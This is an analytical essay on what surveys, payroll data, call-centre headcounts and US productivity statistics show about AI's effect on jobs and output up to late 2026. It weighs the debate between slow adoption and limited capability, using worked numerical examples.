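Light use limits the gains a firm can get, however good the model is. The US employees in the four-country study used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would get 4.5% more done. If it made them 20% faster, they would get 0.9% more done, and much of that would not increase sales. A firm could easily report no effect from either gain.

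This arithmetic doesn't hold for AI agents, because a person can spend ten minutes instructing an agent and then leave it to work for hours. If firms had widely used agents in 2025 that could reliably do a day's skilled work, it would be surprising for nine in ten to notice nothing. The survey results are therefore decent evidence that firms were not getting such work from AI on a large scale between 2023 and 2025. They don't show whether the best models of the time could have done it, and they put no upper limit on what the models of December 2026 can do.

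Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 commonly gave immature technology and uncertain capabilities as reasons, as well as untrained staff and privacy concerns. Since these firms had spent nothing on AI, their answers may reflect its reputation more than any experience of using it.

A forecaster should be just as careful when the reported effects grow. The rise in the UK figure could mean that better models were doing more for each user, or that more people were using models no better than before. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow firms whose use stayed about the same while the models improved. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, which could allow this comparison. Splitting the "over 5%" answer into several ranges would also help, because it would distinguish a firm where AI had doubled output from one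 where it had added 6%.

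## Payroll records and hiring data

Payroll records avoid some weaknesses of executive surveys because they count the people a firm paid each month, whatever its managers believe about AI. But they don't show why a job exists or has disappeared, so researchers infer AI's effect by comparing workers whose jobs AI could plausibly change with those whose jobs it probably couldn't.

### How the comparison works

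Most of these studies start from AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. For one commonly used set of scores, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, averages 0.6. Researchers rank occupations by these averages and usually split the ranking into five groups, called quintiles.

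Researchers then choose a start date, most often November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and compare how employment has changed since then in high- and low-exposure jobs. Suppose high-exposure jobs fall from 1,000 to 900, a 10% drop, while low-exposure jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,050, a 5% gain. The difference-in-differences is −10% minus 5%, or −15 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. Some studies instead report the gap as a shortfall. If high-exposure jobs had also grown by 5%, there would be 1,050 of them, so the actual 900 is a shortfall of 14%.

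The gap measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups grew at similar rates before the start date.

Trouble at particular firms can also produce a gap. In the invented example below, a software firm shrinks by 30% because it lost customers, a retailer grows by 10%, and AI has no effect on either.

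| | High-exposure jobs | Low-exposure jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 1,000 → 700 (−30%) | 100 → 70 (−30%) | 0 |
| Retailer | 100 → 110 (+10%) | 1,000 → 1,100 (+10%) | 0 |
| Both firms together | 1,100 → 810 (−26%) | 1,100 → 1,170 (+6%) | −33 points |

Adding the firms together gives a large gap because most of the software firm's jobs are high-exposure ones. To avoid this, researchers estimate a separate growth rate for every firm in every month (a "firm-time fixed effect") and compare high- and low-exposure jobs only within the same firm. In this example, the within-firm comparison correctly gives a gap of zero. The adjustment can't remove a shock to one occupation at every firm, such as a glut of programmers. It can also remove too much. If AI let a firm shrink all its departments equally, the adjustment would remove that effect too.

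### Young workers in US payrolls

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. The study found no widespread job loss. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile.

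The youngest workers, aged 22 to 25, fared differently. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. This is evidence against many rival explanations, which should affect older workers too. If companies needed less customer service, for example, 45-year-old agents should also have lost jobs.

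The shortfall in young workers came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations. A wave of dismissals would have raised that rate. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude, which distinguish handing a task over to the AI from working on it together. Employment growth among the young was weaker in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ). Working together with AI showed no such pattern. Higher interest rates or worse schooling seem unlikely to explain that difference.

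Education is the most serious rival explanation. In every occupation in the quintile least exposed to AI, at most 35% of workers are college graduates, so a comparison by exposure is also largely a comparison by education. In a longer sample going back to 2018, young workers' employment growth was 18 points weaker in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves a gap of 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

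The smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is the better one if something unrelated to AI, such as pandemic disruption to universities, made recent graduates harder to employ. But AI may be affecting graduates because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so their effects are easy to confuse. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the gap. But the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies and consultancies. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference. This is evidence against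 the main cause being over-hiring in the technology industry or a 2022 change in the US tax treatment of research costs.

Studies disagree on how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that much of the link weakened once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with the ADP records and still found that exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect that the results differ because the studies used different data.

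### The start date and the sample

The size of the decline depends heavily on when the measurement starts. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a pandemic peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The gain had roughly disappeared by November 2022, so the decline measured from the peak is nearly twice the decline measured from that month.

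The fall since then continued for over three years and took these workers about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position, where a simple return to normal should have stopped. Still, the two groups were not moving together before ChatGPT, so the assumption behind the method is doubtful here. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes similar negative effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That is early for ChatGPT to be the cause, since it launched in the last weeks of that year.

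The result also looks weaker outside ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

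ADP's sample also over-represents large firms, and the main analysis includes only firms that survived the whole period. Some of the young people those firms didn't hire may have gone to start-ups. A forecaster can reasonably trust the finding for office industries but should be wary of extrapolating it to the whole country.

The 19% figure also calls for caution because it is not adjusted for firm-level shocks, so it has less protection against the problem in the two-firm example. Earlier versions of the study emphasised adjusted estimates, which showed declines of 13% and then 16%. The current version leads with the unadjusted comparison, which is easier to understand. The adjusted estimates still point towards a decline, but their precision varies between samples and they proved more sensitive to changes in data preparation.

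### Firms and workers that adopted AI

An exposure study doesn't record whether a firm uses AI. Two other groups of researchers tried to measure adoption directly and got different answers.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. The May 2026 version covers 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. They found that junior employment "declines sharply" after adoption. As in the ADP data, the decline came from fewer people entering junior jobs.

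Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark to monthly government records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, and workers said they benefited. But the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individuals or for whole workplaces, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that this also held for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

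AI had changed what Danish workers did on the job, including by creating new tasks, without changing how much they worked or earned. The lack of change in hours and earnings is therefore hard to attribute to a failure to adopt AI.

The findings conflict partly because the Danish records end in 2024 and the US shortfall has grown since. They also rely on different definitions of "adoption". A firm that recruits someone to integrate AI has probably gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. But it may have hired that person as part of a wider plan to employ fewer juniors, in which case its junior employment would fall after "adoption" even if the AI contributed little.

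The Danish comparison, by contrast, could understate AI's effect. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) describes firms that change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI. If Danish employers with and without chatbots all hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to do the work soon, a comparison between them would show no effect. Data on only the earnings and hours of employed people would also miss graduates who never got a job. The workplace totals should reflect some of that missing hiring, but they showed no effect either. Chatbots most likely had little effect on Danish employment up to 2024, though this doesn't rule out a US effect from later and more capable systems.

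### National totals and the missing white-collar jobs

The Yale Budget Lab measured how the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its researchers reasoned that large-scale automation should reduce the number of people in the jobs most at risk. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes the result as stability. In June 2026 the Budget Lab again found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

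This contradicts the ADP findings less than it seems to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022, so this exposed group is under 6% of all employees. A 21-point gap in the group comes to at most about 1.3% of total employment (0.06 × 0.21), spread over more than three years, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss.

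National studies are also sensitive to the choice of exposure score. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used five scores to compare unemployment among more and less exposed workers. It found no detectable difference with three of them and a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points with the other two, according to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five alternative scores, and with each one, employment of the youngest workers fell 10% to 13% in the most exposed quintile. Unemployment is also a poor measure of hiring that never happened, because a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a café isn't unemployed.

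In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a much larger estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

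The 1.5 million shortfall, or 4.5%, is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the 33.4 million there would be if employment had followed its 2005–19 path. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed path. A slowdown in white-collar job growth of only two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for any reason, would account for the entire gap. A path fitted only to the years after the 2008 recession would probably be steeper and make the gap larger.

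The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may have contributed to the decline. It began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's launch, which is too soon for AI to explain its start. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (February 2026) also cites over-hiring, along with automation. It adds that white-collar industries have kept growing economically while employing fewer people, so weak demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

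A smaller finding in the November report is more useful for judging AI's role. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries with widespread AI use was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. A slowdown that affected junior and senior hiring equally would not change this share. However, postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, since employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. The average also includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

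### Call centres

If AI is already replacing customer-support workers, call-centre employment should be falling. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The last eight quarters are the only ones since 2009 in which headcount was lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

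Much like the exposure studies, Revelio also compared call-centre headcount in middle-income countries with headcount in other office and administrative jobs. The two had moved together before ChatGPT's launch, but afterwards call-centre headcount stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office work is therefore an unlikely cause.

Yet the Philippines, one of the industry's main hubs, is still hiring. Its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7% that brought the total to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times.

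Both figures can be right, because companies move call-centre work between countries. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries. If an American company closes a centre of 1,000 people at home and employs 900 in Manila to take over the work, Philippine employment rises and the world total falls. AI might account for the 100 lost jobs, or the company might have used the move to cut a service it thought too generous. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Torsten Slok of Apollo arguing that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. That could happen if cheaper service brought in enough new contracts.

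The industry association has cut its 2028 target for employment across the whole outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The cut may be a response to AI, but the old target may also have been unrealistic, since it required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring also give clients a reason to wait.

If AI could do most of a call-centre agent's job cheaply and reliably, and firms adopted it quickly, global headcount should have fallen by far more than 5.3% in nearly three years. So either AI could not do most of the job for much of that time, or firms have been slow to use it, or customers have been asking for more help. The decline has steepened, which could be because AI is improving or because firms are catching up with what it could do a year or two ago.

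### Inferring capability from a hiring gap

Treating the fall in young people's employment as proof that AI can now do entry-level office work is partly circular, because exposure scores are themselves estimates of what AI can do. For example, customer service scores higher than roofing because someone judged that AI could do more of the work. If a researcher then finds weaker hiring in customer service, a reader who concludes that AI can do the job is repeating the judgment that produced the score.

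Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly used scores generated by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Dominski and Lee (2025) built a score from assessments by newer models, including ChatGPT 4o. A language model's ratings of its own abilities may be too high for some tasks and too low for others, and they omit any parts of a job that aren't on the task list. Scores based on how people use Claude are less circular, although people may use AI for work it does badly.

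The employment data provide a test of the scores, because young people's employment would be unlikely to line up with meaningless scores. But the two could line up because the scores identify office jobs that need a degree, and the education adjustment suggests that this explains some of the result.

Even a perfect comparison of hiring in high-exposure and other jobs would reveal little about how capable AI is, because it measures only the difference between the two groups. If AI could do 30% of the work in high-exposure jobs and none in the others, and hiring fell by the same percentages, the gap would be 30 percentage points. The gap would be the same if AI could do 60% of the work in high-exposure jobs and 30% in the others, although AI would then be far more capable.

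Suppose a forecaster thinks a shortfall like the one in the ADP data is 60% likely if AI can do much of junior office work and 30% likely if it can't, since education, over-hiring or remote work could also have produced it. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a forecaster who starts out 50% confident that AI can do this work should move to 67%. If the exposure scores already contributed to that 50%, the forecaster should not count them again when interpreting the shortfall.

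Hiring data can also reveal reductions that layoff counts miss. Suppose a firm has 1,000 junior staff. A fifth of them leave or are promoted each year, and the firm normally hires 200 to replace them. It then adopts AI and hires only 100 a year. After one year it has 900 juniors, and after two it has 820, an 18% fall without any announced job cuts.

If AI caused only a tenth of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, that would be about 150,000 jobs, slightly more than all the announced cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

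Slow turnover also makes trends harder to interpret. In the example, the firm changes its hiring once, but its junior headcount keeps falling for years towards 500, the level at which 100 people leave and 100 arrive each year. The ADP shortfall could therefore have widened steadily from 15% to 19% even if AI had stopped improving in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the ADP figures every month, presents groups such as young exposed workers as a leading indicator for employment in the wider economy. They may well be, but their headcount still lags behind AI capability. The rate at which firms hire them responds sooner. In the example, it would drop immediately to 100 a year and stay there, showing that the firm had changed its plans only once.

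## National productivity figures and the delay before effects appear

National statistics cover firms that the executive surveys miss, including new ones, and they count extra output even where staffing hasn't changed. If AI were making a large share of workers much more productive, output per hour should eventually rise across the economy. In the United States, it is growing only slightly faster than its long-run average. Forecasters disagree about whether the increase is small because firms are slow to use AI or because AI still can't do enough of their work.

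### What the US figures measure

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose 2.6% and hours worked rose 0.2%. The Bureau calculates output per hour by dividing an index of output, adjusted for price changes, by an index of the hours everyone worked, including business owners and unpaid family members.

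These figures change as better data come in. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the same year's growth at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It also raised the third-quarter growth rate from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. (Both rates are annualised, meaning they are how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.) In an earlier release, the Bureau cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised productivity growth for those years although the output figures had not changed.

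Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was revised from 2.1% to 2.4%, which is only 0.1 points above the recent average, a gap one-third the size of the revision. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

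Output per hour at corporations outside finance rose 5.0% over the year, the figure most suggestive of an AI effect. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1%. But the corporate figure includes companies that sell chips and computing to AI developers, so it could reflect their boom as easily as gains at firms using AI.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter, or about 1.1% in the quarter itself, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP growth indicates productivity growth only when compared with hours worked, and it is just as erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annualised growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

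Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect roughly this if companies were replacing labour with AI, but the share was already falling in the 2000s. It falls whenever businesses' prices rise faster than their labour cost per unit of output, which went up 1.8% over the year. Strong demand or weak competition can make prices rise faster than that cost without any AI.

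Hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year after inflation, far less than productivity. Real wages also stagnated for decades while output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution, according to an article in the IMF's magazine (2025). This time, however, consumer prices explain much of the gap. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) attributes higher energy prices to the fighting with Iran.

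### Building AI and using it

Much of AI's visible effect on GDP comes from spending to build it. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. This spending raises GDP whether or not the AI proves useful.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion for imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports because other countries produced them, so GDP rises by $4 billion. It rises by the same amount even if the data centre is never used. The effect on output per hour is smaller still, because builders and electricians worked many hours to produce that $4 billion.

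Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of AI equipment offset part of the boost in the third quarter. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese news report on the revised figures, puts the total drag from trade at 3.21 percentage points, though this includes imports unrelated to AI and falling exports.

Sales of AI services can also mislead, because they can grow fast for some time while national productivity hardly changes. If a law firm pays $10 million for AI subscriptions and sells no more legal work than before, the AI company has produced $10 million more, but the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount because its costs have risen. GDP rises only if the law firm produces more or frees up people and equipment that someone else puts to use.

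Some gains from AI could also be missing from the productivity figures because of how statisticians adjust for price changes, although nobody knows how many. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. If a program costs 10% more and is 10% more useful, its price for the same quality has not changed. But if statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they record no extra output.

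### Why economists expect a delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been using computers since the 1950s. US productivity growth sped up from the mid-1990s and was roughly twice its earlier rate for about a decade.

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electrification of American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. That saved some fuel, but machines still had to be placed where the shafts could reach them. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings,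 and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

This took decades, partly because replacing a working steam plant was rarely profitable. A summary of David's study, *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, nearly 20 years after the first central power stations opened, and that factory electrification took about 40 years to get halfway. It also reports that manufacturing productivity growth then accelerated by about five percentage points in the 1920s, which David linked to the installation of motors on individual machines. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* attributes the delay in gains to the need for new layouts, skills and business models.

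The delay varies by technology. The IMF magazine article describes the productivity gains from computing and communications as much faster and larger than those from steam, and suggests that societies have become better at using new technologies. Firms can also use AI over the internet with equipment they already own, which was not possible with factory motors.

These stories also come from a biased sample. Economists study the delay before electricity and computers paid off because both eventually did. Technologies whose early results were poor and stayed poor don't become the subject of famous papers. Electricity's 40-year delay shows that a powerful technology can take a long time to affect the statistics, but it doesn't make an unimpressive technology more likely to be powerful.

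Even a clear rise in productivity growth might not last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Once everyone has one, output per hour stays higher, but its growth returns to the earlier rate. The effect lasts longer for a general-purpose technology such as the electric dynamo, which leads to further inventions, and for a tool such as the microscope, which helps people make discoveries. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and persistent effects of this kind, though they see little of them in the productivity data yet.

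### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed that measured productivity can fall, or grow too slowly, because firms are preparing for a new technology. Firms spend working time on new procedures, training and reorganisation. US national accounts treat software and research as investment but leave out most of this other work, so measured productivity dips and later climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

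In the invented example below, a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For the first two years, 10 of them instead reorganise the firm for AI by writing new procedures, tidying its data and retraining their colleagues. In year 3 they return to their old jobs, and the firm produces 5% more than it did before the reorganisation.

| Year | Units produced for sale | Uncounted asset built, at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the asset |
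|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 and after | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 10%, although nobody is working less effectively, because the firm is making something that doesn't appear in the figures. In year 3, measured productivity rises by 17% (105 ÷ 90), but the true improvement is 5%. The firm gave up 20 units and gains 5 a year, so it takes four years to recover them.

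The uncounted asset also distorts estimates of how much of the higher output comes from greater efficiency. Economists subtract the contribution of equipment and software, but not that of the new procedures, because they don't know about that asset. All 5 extra units therefore look like a free gain, even though the firm paid 20 for them.

The distortion seems to have been large for computers. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson included the uncounted assets that went with hardware and software, they estimated that US productivity relative to both labour and capital was about 16% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

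Reorganisation may be hiding AI's effects in a similar way now, depending on how much time firms are spending on it. If US businesses moved 1% of all working hours to reorganisation within a year, measured productivity growth that year would be about one percentage point lower. If they kept it at 1% the next year, growth would return to normal, because the previous year's productivity would already include the loss. To hide gains for several years, the share of hours spent on reorganisation would have to keep rising.

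If an employee costs $100,000 a year, one per cent of their time is worth $1,000. The typical firm in the survey of finance chiefs expected to spend around $300 per employee on AI in 2026. Reorganising may well cost more than the AI itself, as it often did with computers, so a hidden investment of this size is possible. But nobody has measured it directly for AI, and there is no obvious dip in national productivity growth.

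Forecasters have reason to be wary of using the J-curve to excuse weak productivity figures. Weak figures fit the early part of the curve and strong figures fit the later part, so almost any result seems to confirm it. Testing the explanation requires separate evidence of the investment, such as records of the hours staff spent redesigning work, and evidence that firms that invested more went on to do better.

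### Slow adoption or missing capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades because researchers must first invent a method, then companies must build products with it, people and firms must adopt the products, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of language models, which became the basis for code editors that let individuals make simple apps.

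On this view, a better model speeds up only the first stage. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to test it on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change what its doctors do. So even if the models are very good, one would expect productivity figures to have barely moved a few years after ChatGPT. *7. AI*, a newsletter essay on the theory, cites as key evidence for it that about 40% of US adults had used AI by August 2024, but AI made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

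Dwarkesh Patel's best argument for the opposite view, which Patel held in 2025, compares AI with hiring. Companies hire constantly, even though recruits need months to learn the job and good ones are hard to identify in advance. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that a truly human-level AI would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a firm's messages and files within minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the firm could start as many more as it wanted. Patel also borrows a point from the researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly without anyone rebuilding it around them, and AI that could do what they do should fit in just as easily. Firms were not hiring AI on that scale, so Patel concluded that the models could not do the work.

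Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for the podcast. Their work was about five out of ten, and Patel went on paying people to do it. Patel identified the missing ability as learning on the job. An employee remembers feedback, notices small mistakes and improves over the months, while a model largely starts again each session. Slow adoption does not easily explain this case, because the podcast was a tiny business with an enthusiastic owner and no bureaucracy.

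Narayanan and Kapoor's side has a good reply to the hiring comparison. An immigrant accountant takes a job that employers, insurers and courts already understand. There are contracts for it, a manager who knows how to check the work, and a person to hold responsible if money goes missing. Even so, many immigrants wait years for a licence to practise. A firm that gives its accounts to an AI has to work out for itself what contracts it needs, how to check the work and who is responsible for losses, however good the AI is.

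The reply is weaker when people only need AI for a draft or a calculation, since someone can check the result as they would a colleague's. If AI were as capable as a good employee, competitors would also gain a large cost advantage by taking the legal risk, and some would surely try.

The two explanations also overlap. Suppose AI can do 70% of each bookkeeper's work. The remaining 30% doesn't fill a job, so the firm has to pool those tasks, decide who does them and set up checks on the AI. The firm has to reorganise only because the AI can't do all the work, though an outside observer would call this slow adoption. If a later model could do everything, the firm could skip most of the reorganisation. Better models can therefore shorten the delay, and the electric motor is an uncertain guide because it couldn't help redesign a factory.

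Patel's argument therefore rules out less than it seems to. The absence of mass hiring is good evidence that no affordable AI could replace a whole office worker in 2025, but poor evidence about whether AI could do 20% or 70% of the work, because firms might need to do a lot of awkward reorganising in either case.

In November 2026, Patel brought the expected arrival of superintelligence forward to 2030 at the latest, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that the models' poor learning limits their productivity. Patel writes of a system like GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." However, Patel now expects AI to speed up AI research enough to supply the missing abilities. A forecaster could thus accept everything Patel said in 2025 about weak economic effects and still expect very capable AI soon.

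Narayanan's position has also moved slightly. In 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applied the theory even to AI that improves itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending it "unless and until" there is a break such as self-improvement, while maintaining that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do.

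### Testing the two explanations

The explanations imply different patterns of adoption. If organisations are the bottleneck, firms should get more from the same model each year as they learn to use it, and a better model should make little immediate difference. If capability is the bottleneck, use should jump within months of a model becoming good enough for some job, then level off until the next improvement.

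The share of US businesses using AI rose from about 17% to 25% in 11 months, but this could reflect either better models or firms learning to use AI, because the models improved throughout. AI has spread across firms faster than electricity spread across factories, though its share of work hours in 2024, 0.5% to 3.5%, looks more like electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. A better test would follow firms that stayed on an old model after a new one came out. If they kept improving as fast as firms that switched, learning to use AI would matter more than the new model.

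AI-native firms, those founded around AI, provide a second test because they have no old departments to reorganise. If old habits are holding established firms back, AI-native firms should produce far more per worker than competitors with access to the same models. If the cause is instead the limits of the models, the new firms should face the same limits and have to hire people for the work the models can't do.

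Such firms could be doing very well without much effect on national figures. If 1% of workers were at firms three times as productive as average, and everyone else's productivity was unchanged, national output per worker would be 2% higher (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02). Spread over five years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, hardly more than the latest revision to the annual figure. Looking only at successful start-ups also overstates the gains because it leaves out the ones that failed. A fair comparison would include failed start-ups, count contractors and the cost of computing, and cover firms that use AI to sell other services, such as legal advice or bookkeeping.

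Tasks that need little reorganisation are the best test of whether slow adoption is the main obstacle. If it is, AI should already have large effects wherever one willing person can use it alone, and in mathematics it does. According to Patel, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. No firm had to reorganise its departments first. But a proof is hard to price in the national accounts, so this large advance in capability added almost nothing to GDP.

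Patel's editing jobs also needed no reorganisation, but AI did badly at them. The contrast suggests that AI's capability is uneven, and strongest where it can check its own answers. *Lab vs. Life* similarly compares AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for 20 years because each stage needs trials on real roads. The cars progressed slowly partly because they lacked capability, but the engineers could solve that problem only by putting cars on roads, which is itself a form of adoption.

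The evidence up to 2025 suggests that AI did not replace whole jobs because it was not capable enough, since even eager users with simple tasks had to keep their human staff. Slow adoption is a better explanation for narrower tasks that AI could already do well but that firms had not yet given it. As models improve, slow adoption probably explains more of the effect missing from the national figures, though there is little data yet on models released in 2026.

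### How much a flat series can show

A productivity series that shows no AI effect is evidence against high capability only if the effect should have appeared by now. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that AI became highly capable at some date. If it did, the forecaster thinks the delay before productivity visibly responds is equally likely to be 2, 5, 10 or 20 years. If it did not, the series would certainly stay flat.

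| Years without a visible effect | Probability of a series this flat if capability is high | Forecaster's probability of high capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 6 | 50% | 33% |
| 11 | 25% | 20% |

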